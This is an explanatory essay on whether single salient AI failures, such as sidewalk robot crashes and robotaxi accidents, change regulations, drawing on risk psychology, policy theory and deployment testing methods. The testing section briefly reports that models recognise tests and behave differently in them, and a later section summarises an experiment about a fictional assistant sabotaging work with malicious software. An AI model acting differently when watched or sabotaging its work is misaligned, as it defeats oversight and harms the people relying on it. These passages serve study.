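# How Single Salient Incidents Reshape AI Rules, and What That Implies for Deployment Testing

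## The question, and the terms it needs

Legislators and regulators have written several rules for AI systems after single failures that made the news: a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, a man's arrest after a false facial recognition match, a teenager's death after long conversations with a chatbot. Other failures happen thousands of times without making the news, though together they may do more harm. Developers cannot test for every failure before release, so they have to decide which to look for first. A developer who expects one dramatic accident to lead to a ban has a reason to test for that accident, even when a more common fault hurts more people. Whether that is a good reason depends partly on whether single accidents change the rules.

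In this invented example, a company runs a fleet of delivery robots on city pavements, and the robots fail in two ways. In mode A, a robot bumps into a pedestrian. These bumps cause 2,000 minor injuries a year, mostly bruises and scraped shins. In mode B, a robot comes to rest against a person who has fallen and pins them there until somebody lifts it away. This happens about once in five years, and the company counts each case as equal to 100 minor injuries. If the test team has time to work on only one mode before the next software release, which should it choose?

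Someone who adds up injuries will say mode A, but someone who imagines the video of mode B may well say mode B, and may add that the city council would remove the robots from the pavement within weeks, after which the company could fix nothing. Both answers have some merit.

Chicago offers a rough real-life parallel. About 100 sidewalk robots from two companies, Serve Robotics and Coco Robotics, deliver restaurant food there under a city pilot programme. By December 2025, a resident's petition to pause the programme had gathered over 350 incident reports, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). On 22 March 2026 a Serve robot went through the glass wall of a bus shelter, and two days later a Coco robot hit another shelter. Nobody was hurt, but video of the crashes went viral, according to *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists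 say* (2026), an article reposted by the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, which studies robotics. Serve was still expanding in December 2026, when CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026) reported that it was adding three more neighbourhoods. The pilot lapses after May 2027 unless the city council acts, so the crashes may still count against the robots.

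### Salient incidents, statistical harm and expected harm

A salient incident is a single failure that draws public attention far beyond its share of the total harm. The Chicago shelter crashes are an example, because they injured no one and a great many people watched them. A disaster that kills thousands and fills the news for a month is not salient in this sense, because the attention is roughly in proportion to the harm.

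Statistical harm is large in total but spread over many cases, none of which stands out. Mode A is an example. Companies have weaker reasons to prevent such harm, because victims who do not know of each other seldom sue or organise. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, states that private firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to a source.

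Counts of either kind mean little without the exposure, which is the amount of use that produced them. After the second shelter crash, Coco vice president Carl Hansen said the company's robots had covered more than a million miles of deliveries without an incident of that type. People who wanted the robots paused collected the petition's 350 reports, which come with no comparable measure of use.

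Expected harm is the probability of a failure multiplied by the size of the harm it would cause. For a recurring failure, the yearly rate replaces the probability. Mode A therefore has an expected harm of 2,000 minor injuries a year, and mode B, with a one-in-five chance of a harm of size 100, has an expected harm of 20.

The exchange rate of 100 to one has a precedent. When the US agency that regulates trucks and buses evaluates a safety rule, it compares injuries by treating each as a fraction of a death. *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025) counts a minor injury as 0.003 of a death, a severe one as 0.266 and a critical one as 0.593. A severe injury is thus worth about 89 minor ones and a critical injury about 198, so an entrapment valued at 100 minor injuries ranks slightly above a severe injury. If the trapped person died every time, the size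 would be 333 and the expected harm of mode B would rise to about 67 a year, still far below 2,000.

The scale gives a score of zero to any encounter that injures nobody, so it misses the fright of a near miss or the difficulty of a wheelchair user who finds a robot blocking the kerb ramp. It also leaves out public anger. Expected harm describes the failure, but it doesn't measure how much of that harm an hour of testing would remove.

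### The kinds of rule

Several things besides laws constrain the makers of AI systems, though most people think of a law when they hear that an accident "changed the rules." These constraints change at very different speeds.

Legislatures pass statutes, which bind everyone in the jurisdiction. Bengio and colleagues note that major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best AI systems improve from month to month. California's regulation of self-driving cars is an example. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, traces this history from a 2012 statute that allowed testing on public roads. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) took until 2018 to finish its rules for driverless cars. A second statute, in 2024, allowed police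 to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but only from 1 January 2026.

As that example shows, legislatures often leave the detail to an agency, which writes regulations, and these are slow too. *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 federal rules issued between 2006 and 2008. They took about four years on average, with a range from about one year to nearly fourteen. The figures are old and the sample is small, but California's latest rules for self-driving vehicles still took 20 months from first draft to adoption. Federal agencies must normally ask for public comment before they issue a final rule, but they can skip that step for "good cause". GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) found that, outside the pandemic years, agencies issued only two to ten major rules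 a year without the usual advance notice. Its examples of good cause are natural disasters and public health emergencies, and one accident with an AI system might not qualify.

An agency order is quicker, because the agency addresses it to particular companies under powers it already has. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) uses its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* to make named manufacturers and operators report certain crashes that involve automated driving. NHTSA issued the third amended version on 24 April 2025, and it took effect on 16 June, less than eight weeks later.

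An authority that grants operating permits can attach conditions to them or revoke them, sometimes very quickly. After a test car belonging to the developer Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021, the California DMV soon revoked the company's permit. When it reinstated the permit the following year, it required a safety driver. Until April 2026, the DMV's only formal penalties were suspension and revocation. It can now also limit a fleet's size, operating area or hours. The same package of rules loosened other restrictions by opening California's roads to driverless heavy trucks.

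In a settlement, a company sued by an agency or an injured person agrees to terms that a judge can enforce. Settlements usually bind one company and can arrive very late. In December 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to stop using facial recognition for surveillance for five years to settle charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The conduct had run from 2012 to 2020, according to The Record's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using AI facial recognition following abuses*.

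City councils and police departments can act much faster. In Glendale, California, a single 3–2 vote halted the sidewalk robots until officials could learn more about them (Restaurant Business, *California city presses pause on food delivery robots*). The mayor's office announced Chicago's ordinance in July 2022 (City of Chicago (2022)), and the council approved it the same year. A police chief can often issue a written order, without a vote, to change how officers may use a tool such as face matching.

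The last kind of rule is the kind that companies set for themselves. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said that the company immediately began changing its software so that its robots slow down near bus shelters. Coco told its remote operators never to drive through a shelter, even if the way looked clear. The largest AI developers have more formal rules. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated documents describing the safeguards they will add if a model turns out to have certain dangerous abilities. Companies can quickly adopt or drop rules of this kind, and Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found uneven compliance with earlier voluntary commitments.

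The faster rule changes in this list are mostly narrower. A change made within a month of an accident is likely to be a permit decision, a city vote or a company's new instruction, and to affect one firm or one town. A statute passed two years later affects far more people, but by then many other events could also explain it.

### Deployment testing

Deployment testing covers the checks on an AI system before release, during a staged release and while it is in use. These stages catch different failures, so choosing between mode A and mode B is partly a choice of method.

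First, before release, the developer runs the system through a fixed set of tasks and scores the results. For the robot, that might mean many thousands of simulated trips past simulated pedestrians, then trips among staff in a closed yard. These tests will reveal Mode A, because it is common, but almost certainly not Mode B, which the whole fleet produces only once in five years of ordinary work. Such tests also have a general weakness, which Bengio and colleagues describe for large AI models: test conditions differ from real use, and models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them.

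Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave. A tester looking for mode B would lie down on the pavement at dusk in a dark coat, half behind a parked bicycle, and see what the robot did, rather than wait for someone to fall over. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the developer of ChatGPT organises such work with outside experts. Staff first choose the areas to probe and form a starting hypothesis for each about who might be harmed and how. They then decide which version of the system to give testers, since an early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, while a late one shows what the public will use. Testers receive instructions and a format for recording their findings, which staff then sort against company policy. This method can uncover unexpected behaviour.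 Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can hold a spoken conversation, found that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice.

Bengio and colleagues warn that bugs often escape red teams, especially when the testers have little time or access, so a failure to find a risk is weak evidence that the risk is low. The outcome also depends on who the testers are and what they are told to look for. A red team briefed on the assumption that mode A matters most will probably report little about mode B.

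In a staged release, the developer first limits the system to a few users or places, then widens access as results come in. California requires staged release for self-driving vehicles. Under the rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must start with a safety driver on board, move to driverless testing and only then apply to run a commercial service. Each phase of testing requires 50,000 miles for ordinary vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to operate.

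Monitoring, which continues once the public is using the system, is the stage that makes statistical harm visible. Driverless cars had been stopping in traffic lanes for years, and according to the California State Assembly, the DMV knew of these stoppages only through social media and news reports. Companies must now report each stoppage, including its length in minutes and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle. Those with testing permits must also report hard braking on faster roads. A single sudden stop would not make the news, but rear-end collisions make up a large share of these vehicles' crashes.

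Regression tests check that an old failure has not returned, since a fix made in March can disappear in a June update. For a delivery robot, the test might be a clean glass shelter under a grey sky, rerun before every new version goes out. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI builds similar checks from red-team findings. For the image generator DALL-E 3, staff took prompts that testers had written, had GPT-4 produce many more like them, and used an automatic grader to check that the system refused or rewrote each forbidden request. They acknowledge that the results of a one-off red-teaming exercise go out of date as the product changes, which makes repeatable checks more important. Regression tests take little effort to rerun once they exist, but they focus attention on failures that have already happened and that somebody noticed.

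### Two questions

Do single salient incidents change the rules for AI? A rule that follows an accident may also have earlier causes, which are easy to overlook because the accident and the rule make a tidy story. San Francisco's transport authority was already complaining to the state about stalled robotaxis in January 2023, nine months before the crash in which one dragged a pedestrian. A law that passed in 2024 could owe something to both the complaints and the crash.

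Whether testing priorities should follow depends on whether salient incidents do change rules. If they do, mode B could cause harm that the injury count leaves out, because it could set off a backlash, meaning public anger that leads to restrictions, lawsuits or the withdrawal of the product. If a ban moved deliveries back to cars, and the cars hurt more people than the robots had, the backlash would harm the public as well as the company. If most such incidents instead pass, as the Chicago shelter crashes have so far, there is less extra reason to put mode B first. A company that still does so uses its testing time to protect its own reputation while mode A goes on injuring 2,000 people a year.

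## Why one failure can draw more attention than thousands

If a delivery robot pinned somebody to the pavement, the video would probably lead the local news, while few people outside the company would ever hear of the 2,000 bumps and bruises. Salience is separate from severity, frequency and novelty, and in real cases they don't always go together, so the extra attention doesn't necessarily mean that the entrapment was worse, rarer or stranger.

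Severity, frequency and novelty don't fully explain how much attention an incident gets. Homicide and suicide both end in death, and in American figures from a 1978 study, quoted by Pachur (2024) in *The perception of dramatic risks*, homicide was 23% less frequent than suicide. Yet newspapers reported homicide 9.6 times as often and gave it 15 times as much space, although murder is not new. Shark attacks were not new either when they caused a public outcry in the summer of 2001 and Florida eventually passed legislation. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, point out that there was no reliable evidence of an increase in attacks. A hazard can also be both severe and frequent and still attract little notice. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, put American deaths from poor diet and lack of exercise at 300,000 a year, and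 note that the subject received almost no attention as a national problem around 1980, when the country was worrying about toxic waste dumps. Novelty alone may not attract notice either. A robot that waits ten minutes beside a puddle because it has mistaken it for a hole may be making a mistake no robot has made before, but passersby will probably pay it little attention.

Psychologists and legal scholars have proposed several explanations for why one case can outweigh many. More than one can apply at once, and some have much stronger evidence than others.

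### Ease of recall

In 1973, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A man judging the risk of a heart attack at his age, for example, thinks of friends who have had one. This usually works because common events leave more memories, but it can go wrong when the memories come from television.

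In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues told people the annual US death toll for one cause as a reference point, then asked them to estimate the toll for each of 41 causes. Participants overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. Beyond that pattern, they guessed too high for botulism, tornadoes, floods and homicide, and too low for asthma, diabetes, stroke and heart disease. They could not correct these errors even when told to. Newspaper coverage was skewed in the same direction, and the researchers suggested that it might be one source of the bias.

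Textbooks have repeated this result ever since, but half of it has not held up. Pachur analysed the original study alongside two later ones, from Germany and Switzerland, that had collected both kinds of data. The three samples were small, at 45, 85 and 74 people. Pachur ranked the causes of death by actual toll, media coverage and people's estimates, and converted each rank to a score between 0 and 1. A cause that ranks 11th from the bottom of the 41 in actual deaths scores 0.25. If it ranks 31st from the bottom in media coverage, it scores 0.75 there, so the coverage distorts it by +0.5.

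The media over-represented dramatic deaths in all three countries. People's own estimates showed a reliable bias of this kind only in the 1978 data, and the pooled evidence favoured no such bias. Pachur's further analyses suggest that people draw on deaths among those they know rather than on the news. Some bias may remain, because ranks can miss finer distortions, but readers seem able to discount the headlines when they have better information. They may lack it for AI, since very few people know anybody hit by a robotaxi, whereas most know somebody who has had a stroke. This is an extrapolation from Pachur's explanation, which Pachur tested only on ordinary causes of death.

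### Dread and unfamiliarity

People can also fear a hazard out of proportion to its death toll even when they estimate that toll correctly. The psychologists who ran the 1978 study had several groups rate the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies. Experts rated surgery, swimming and X-rays as riskier than lay people did, and nuclear power as much less risky. The experts' ratings stayed close to the death statistics, while lay people took other features into account. Later work grouped these features into two clusters, dread and unfamiliarity. People dread hazards that they feel they cannot control and that might kill many at once. Unfamiliar hazards are new, invisible or slow to show their effects. Nuclear power rates high on both.

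In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, leaked coolant. The presidential commission that investigated expected less than one extra case of cancer. Zeckhauser and Sunstein say the accident stopped construction of new American nuclear plants for 30 years, and argue that the coal and oil plants that took their place surely did more damage to health. They give the accident too much weight, since utilities had been cancelling reactors for several years because of cost. But it still harmed the industry more than the number of victims would predict, partly because *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a narrowly avoided nuclear disaster, had reached cinemas the same month.

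People are also more alarmed by a risk when someone else imposes it. Zeckhauser and Sunstein describe a 1998 experiment by Peter Sandman and colleagues that compared reactions to nuclear waste and to radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into basements. Although the risks and consequences were identical, people felt far more threatened by the waste and were more willing to act against it. The difference was almost as large as the effect of raising the risk 4,000-fold. When a delivery robot hits a pedestrian, the risk is more like nuclear waste than radon, because a company put the robot there and the pedestrian had no say in it.

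### What an accident portends

Analysts who compare dams, aircraft and roads have to decide how one large accident weighs against many small ones. Under one family of proposals, the harm to society from N deaths in a single accident is proportional to N^α. If 100 people die in separate crashes, the total harm is 100 units whatever the value of α, because 1 to any power is 1. If they all die in one crash, the harm is 100 units when α = 1, but 1,000 when α = 1.5 and 10,000 when α = 2. Many analysts thought that α should exceed 1 because they considered a single disaster worse than the same number of scattered deaths.

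In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) rejected all formulas that calculate an accident's social cost from the number of deaths, N, alone, including N^α for any α. They argued that accidents are "signals of future trouble". The damage an accident does to society depends largely on its signal value, meaning how much it raises people's estimates of the probability and seriousness of later accidents. Three Mile Island had no deaths, so N^α gives it a cost of zero for any positive α. Any function of N alone must also assign equal cost to two train crashes that each kill 20 people, even if a landslide caused one and the other exposed a brake defect in every train of that model. Slovic and colleagues wanted analysts to drop such formulas and model in detail the events likely to follow an accident.

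A strong reaction to a signal can be rational. Suppose a city thinks there is a 95% chance that a robot's design is sound, in which case the fleet traps somebody in one month out of 60, and a 5% chance that it has a hidden flaw, in which case the fleet traps somebody in one month out of two. The chance of an entrapment in any month is then about 4%. If a robot traps somebody in the first month, the chance of a flaw rises from 5% to about 61% by Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence), because an entrapment is 30 times as likely with the flaw as without it. The chance of another entrapment the next month rises from 4% to about 31%. Even if the victim was only bruised, the incident is evidence about every robot in the fleet.

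The result depends heavily on the 5% starting chance. If the city had started with a chance of one in 1,000, the accident would have raised it only to about 3%. A company and its critics can therefore agree on every fact about an accident and still disagree about how alarming it is, because they had different opinions of the product beforehand.

### Probability neglect

Someone who reads an accident as a signal is still thinking about probabilities. But Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that people feeling strong emotion tend to respond to how bad an outcome would be and largely ignore how unlikely it is.

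In a 2001 experiment, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The median answer was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. For the same chances of a painful electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10.

Zeckhauser and Sunstein ran two experiments on Harvard law students. In one, students stated the most they would pay to remove a cancer risk of either one in 100,000 or one in 1,000,000 from arsenic in drinking water. Half read only that the risk was of cancer, and the others read a description of a "very gruesome and intensely painful" disease eating away at the internal organs. In the other experiment, students named the payment they would demand to accept a 100% or 1% chance of a painful but harmless electric shock, either that day or a year later. To encourage honest answers, the researchers set a price, and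 anyone who asked for less would take part at that price.

| Experiment | Version | Chance of harm | Mean | Median | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arsenic, payment to remove the risk | Plain description | 1 in 100,000 | $241 | $100 | 20 |
| | Plain description | 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 | $25 | 19 |
| | Vivid description | 1 in 100,000 | $250 | $100 | 13 |
| | Vivid description | 1 in 1,000,000 | $212 | $200 | 15 |
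| Shock, payment demanded | Same day | 100% | $1,283 | $50 | 12 |
| | Same day | 1% | $661 | $50 | 23 |
| | A year later | 100% | $1,966 | $100 | 14 |
| | A year later | 1% | $824 | $50 | 21 |

If the students had paid in proportion to the arsenic risk, they would have offered ten times as much to remove the larger risk as the smaller one. Their average offer was about four times as large with the plain description and barely larger with the vivid one. The answer sheet may partly explain this, because it listed fixed sums from $0 to "$800 or more". The vivid description raised the median offer for the smaller risk to $200, so the sheet could not record a tenfold increase.

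In the shock experiment, Zeckhauser and Sunstein found no significant difference between the prices people demanded for a certain shock and for a one-in-a-hundred chance of one. They had also expected a year of waiting to make people more anxious and so raise their price, but found no significant effect. A few enormous demands pulled up the averages, and groups of 12 to 23 students are too small to rule out a modest effect of probability. Still, the median price was $50 in both cases, even though one shock was 100 times as likely as the other. If city councillors react as these students did, they may not much care, after watching the video, whether robots trap somebody every five years or every fifty.

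### Availability cascades

Fear also spreads from person to person. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade when it reinforces itself. Somebody voices a fear, others repeat it, and each repetition makes the fear easier to recall and so more plausible to the next listener. In the informational half of a cascade, people who know little about a risk treat their neighbours' apparent belief as evidence, which is often sensible. In the reputational half, people who doubt the danger keep quiet or play along because they want approval and doubt looks callous. If millions of people watch a crash and each becomes frightened independently, there is no cascade, however large the outcry.

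Availability entrepreneurs try to start cascades by focusing public attention on a chosen problem. They may be activists, officials, journalists or companies. Kuran and Sunstein mention businesses that publicise enormous punitive damages awards to win support for limits on lawsuits.

They illustrate this with Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples to keep them on the tree longer. In January 1989, halfway through a two-year study by its manufacturer, Uniroyal, interim results linked high doses of UDMH, which makes up about 1% of Alar, to tumours in rodents. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, extrapolated that between 4,700 and 6,200 preschool children would develop cancer, or one in 4,200 of those exposed. The television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast the claim against a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones, and the actress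 Meryl Streep founded a campaign group. The NRDC had planned for shoppers to hear the message from many outlets in a short time, so that the story would keep going by itself.

Shops and schools removed apples, which gave parents who had never heard of UDMH a reason to think that someone knew of a danger. One caller asked whether apple juice could go down the drain or had to go to a toxic waste dump. Officials had little to gain from urging patience about cancer in children. By the time the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced its own estimate of one in 111,000, demand for apples had collapsed. Uniroyal stopped selling Alar in the United States later that year, and the apple industry in Washington State alone lost at least $125 million in six months.

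Kuran and Sunstein regard the Alar scare as a mistake. The EPA later lowered its estimate of the cancer risk to one in 250,000, about a sixtieth of the NRDC's figure, and a United Nations panel concluded that Alar was not dangerous to people. But Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge a 1998 newspaper article in which David Rall and Philip Landrigan maintained that the case against Alar rested on solid science. When growers sued CBS, which broadcast *60 Minutes*, the judge held that they could not prove the network's statements false. Even one in 250,000 is four times the one-in-a-million level that American regulators have often used as a benchmark.

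The Alar case also shows a limit of the theory. True beliefs can spread through cascades too, and Kuran and Sunstein count the struggle for black civil rights among their examples. Calling public anger a cascade therefore doesn't show whether the danger is real. They picked Alar and their other main cases because they judged the scientific evidence weak, and they say that disagreeing about one case is not a reason to reject the general argument. That is fair, but it means that the cases only illustrate the theory and do not test it.

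### Judging every AI by one

An AI developer has reason to worry about accidents involving other AI systems, because the public may hold them against its own product. Longoni and colleagues call this algorithmic transference. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues in which more than 3,000 people read about wrong decisions in government welfare programmes. Participants generalised an AI's failure to other AIs more readily than a human's failure to other humans. Longoni and colleagues explained this by saying that people see algorithms as more alike than humans are.

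Manoli and colleagues studied deliberate wrongdoing. In their first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant installed malicious software on purpose, to have an excuse for falling behind, and disrupted its colleagues' work. In the other, it installed ordinary software and did its job. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely chatbot assistants in general, or human assistants in general, were to do various immoral things. The sabotage raised the average rating from 2.74 to 3.93 for chatbots and from 2.67 to 3.49 for human assistants. It accounted for about 13% of the variation in ratings once the other factors were set aside (partial eta squared = 0.13), just below the 0.14 that psychologists conventionally call large. The increase was not significantly bigger for chatbots than for humans.

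The double standard appeared only in the second experiment, with 684 people. The assistant, now named Ezal, was either an AI or a human, and participants rated "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". Ezal's sabotage raised the rating for AIs from 2.51 to 3.61 when Ezal was an AI, but raised the rating for humans only from 4.05 to 4.15 when Ezal was human. The partial eta squared for this difference was 0.04, a fairly small effect. Manoli and colleagues suspect that people see humans as varied and AIs as much alike.

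The term "double standard" is too harsh, because even after the sabotage, participants rated AIs less likely to behave immorally (3.61) than humans (4.15). They started with a better opinion of AIs, and one bad example damaged it. The second experiment also changed several details at once, so it is hard to say which one protected the reputation of humans, and nobody measured whether the effect lasted beyond the questionnaire.

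People who use an AI repeatedly seem to change their minds more slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with one simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, and the AI's accuracy differed between tasks. Participants carried some of their beliefs from one task to the next, so that someone who ended a task rating the AI's accuracy 10 points higher began the next rating it 3 to 4 points higher. Within each task, however, they revised their beliefs at only about half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes. A user's own experience may therefore soften the effect of a single failure, but someone who has only read about robotaxis has no such experience.

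### Blaming the driver

Sometimes people direct their anger at a human instead. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) describes three online studies, with 786, 779 and 973 Americans. Participants read stories in which a pedestrian dies in an accident involving a car whose control is shared by a main driver and a backup, each either a human or a machine. They rated on a 100-point scale how much blame each driver deserved and how far each had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

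Participants blamed human and machine drivers about equally when only one driver made a mistake, but they blamed the machine less when both did. In the first study, a machine that was driving and failed to avoid the pedestrian received a blame score of 57, while the human who failed to step in received 73. When the roles were reversed, the machine scored 53 and the human 78. Two machines that made the same mistakes scored about 68 each. The second study included a car with no human driver, and blame for the car or its maker rose to 76. The third study used dilemmas in which the car had to hit either one person or five, and the difference in blame between human and machine disappeared.

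Awad and colleagues saw the same pattern in the first death in a Tesla on Autopilot, in May 2016. Neither the car nor its driver braked for a lorry crossing the road. Reporters repeated a rumour that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but later investigation found no evidence of this. Awad and colleagues concluded that the public may under-react to faults in cars that share control with a person. They expected juries to be too lenient with manufacturers, and thought that federal safety rules might have to make up for that leniency.

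This fits the spillover experiments better than it first appears. Ezal had no supervisor to share the blame, and a robotaxi has no driver, so the same software fault may cause far more anger in a driverless car than in one where somebody was supposed to be watching. However, blaming a machine on a questionnaire is not the same as supporting a ban, and Awad and colleagues collected these answers in 2017, when few people had ridden in a driverless car. They did identify one kind of shared-control crash that might provoke an over-reaction, in which a human is driving correctly and the machine overrides the human and kills somebody. In the first study, participants gave that machine 84 points of blame and the human 19.

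## When an incident can be said to have changed a rule

Public anger after an accident leads to a rule only if somebody in government acts on it, and often nobody does. In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" for something that draws officials' attention to a neglected problem. Kingdon, who had interviewed people working on American health and transport policy, used the term loosely to cover disasters, symbols that suddenly caught on (as the CAT scanner did for the rising cost of medicine), and politicians' own experiences of a problem.

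Another political scientist, Thomas Birkland, gave the term "focusing event" a narrower meaning that researchers could measure in *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. By his definition, quoted in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), the event is sudden and relatively rare. It harms a particular place or community, or reveals that such harm is possible, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland speaks of "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention one will get. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) suggests looking for the effects in the two years afterwards.

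A delivery robot that pinned someone to the pavement would fit this definition. The 2,000 yearly bumps would not, because the city council would see them, if at all, as a figure in a report. Kingdon called such figures indicators and thought it often takes an event to make officials notice them.

A new rule needs more than attention. Kingdon described policymaking as three mostly independent streams: problems competing for notice, policies that specialists have already worked out, and politics, meaning the balance of parties, interest-group pressure and the national mood. A policy window opens when somebody can join all three. In the robot's case, the video supplies the problem, a draft speed limit in a council officer's files supplies the policy, and a council majority willing to upset the restaurants supplies the politics. Policy entrepreneurs are people who wait for such a moment with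 a solution ready. They have to hurry, because alarm fades as the drawbacks of acting become clear, and delay helps their opponents.

Birkland concludes that events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but do not create new politics by themselves. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, for instance, ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that windows for policy change seldom open after one-off events and tend to open as experience of a problem accumulates.

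### Four roles

Saying that an accident changed a rule is a claim about what would have happened without the accident. Suppose a robot pins somebody and the city council then passes an ordinance. The accident could have played any of four roles.

The accident was the sole cause if the council had never thought of regulating robots and would not have regulated them otherwise. It was an accelerator if the council already had a draft requiring contact sensors, due for a vote next year, and passed it within a month. It was a justification if somebody wanted a rule for other reasons and used the accident to argue for it. For example, delivery drivers worried about their jobs might have been asking for a cap on the number of robots, and got one after the accident. It was a coincidence if the city's pilot programme was expiring that month and the council passed the renewal terms it had always intended.

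One law can mix these roles, since legislators often put several people's wishes into the same bill, so it is better to ask the question of each clause than of the whole law.

### Four tests

Nobody can rerun history without the accident, but four kinds of evidence help to tell the roles apart.

The draft test checks whether a version of the rule, or an organised demand for it, existed before the incident. If either did, the incident was not the rule's only cause.

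The speed test measures the time between the incident and the rule. Suppose that a council passes an ordinance about robots once every two years on average, at random times. The chance that one follows a given accident within two months by coincidence is 1 − e^(−2/24), or about 8%. Within a year it is 1 − e^(−12/24), or about 39%, so a gap of eleven months is only weak evidence that the accident led to the rule. But GAO found that federal rules took about four years on average, so a long, detailed rule that appears within weeks of an incident was probably drafted before it.

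The text test compares what the rule requires with what went wrong. A requirement that robots back away when they touch a person would address the entrapment, but a cap on fleet size mostly wouldn't.

The comparison test is to look at similar incidents elsewhere. If five cities had entrapments and only one passed a rule, something about that city matters as much as the accident. Birkland notes that people in different countries drew different conclusions from the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima.

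| Role | Draft | Speed | Text | Similar incidents elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole cause | None before the incident | Slow enough for somebody to write the rule from scratch | Addresses the failure | Usually lead to rules |
| Accelerator | Already covers the same danger | Fast | Addresses the failure | Lead to rules where a draft is ready |
| Justification | Exists, but for another purpose | Fast | Goes beyond the failure or misses it | Lead to different rules, depending on who has power |
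| Coincidence | Exists, with its own timetable | Follows the timetable | Unchanged by the incident | Make no difference to the rules |

Real cases rarely fit one row in every column, and the evidence for some columns may be missing.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

Thalidomide was a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in the late 1950s and soon in dozens of other countries, where many doctors recommended it for morning sickness. It caused birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, many of whom had shortened or missing limbs. It never went on general sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve it without better safety data. But the manufacturer, Richardson-Merrell, had already sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 American doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients in an unregulated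 trial. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* puts the number of affected births in the United States at 17.

In October 1962 Congress passed a law that still shapes how companies develop drugs. Thalidomide fails the draft test for being the law's sole cause, although accounts of thalidomide often treat the law as its direct result. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly over high prices and misleading advertising. His original bill could not find enough support in the Senate, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* recounts that Kefauver told the press about thalidomide in July 1962 to revive the bill. He later said that it had been losing momentum. Kefauver closely fits Kingdon's description of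 a policy entrepreneur.

The speed test gives strong evidence that thalidomide mattered. Both houses passed the revised bill unanimously on 2 October, less than three months after the story reached the press, and President Kennedy signed it eight days later. The bill had made little progress for years, so it seems unlikely to have passed that autumn for some unrelated reason.

The text test separates the law's provisions into two groups. FDA officials drafted one group specifically to prevent another thalidomide disaster. These provisions required researchers to obtain patients' informed consent, which addressed what had gone wrong in the American trial, and required companies to report serious side effects. A company could also no longer start selling a drug just because the FDA had missed a deadline.

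But the law also required companies to prove that a drug worked, which would not have stopped thalidomide, because it was an effective sedative. Other clauses regulated prescription drug advertising and the marketing of generics, which had concerned Kefauver long before anybody in Washington was talking about birth defects. He also wanted more price competition, but Congress dropped most of the clauses meant to increase it.

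In Britain, thalidomide led to a Committee on the Safety of Drugs and a "yellow card" system for reporting adverse reactions, according to *Phenylbutazone (Bute, PBZ, EPZ)*, a history of another drug. British officials had considered controlling the cost of medicines in the 1950s but decided against it, to avoid trouble with an industry that exported heavily. Thalidomide led to new safety measures in both countries, but only the United States had a senator with an unfinished campaign against the drug companies. These two cases fit the point well, but they are too few to prove it.

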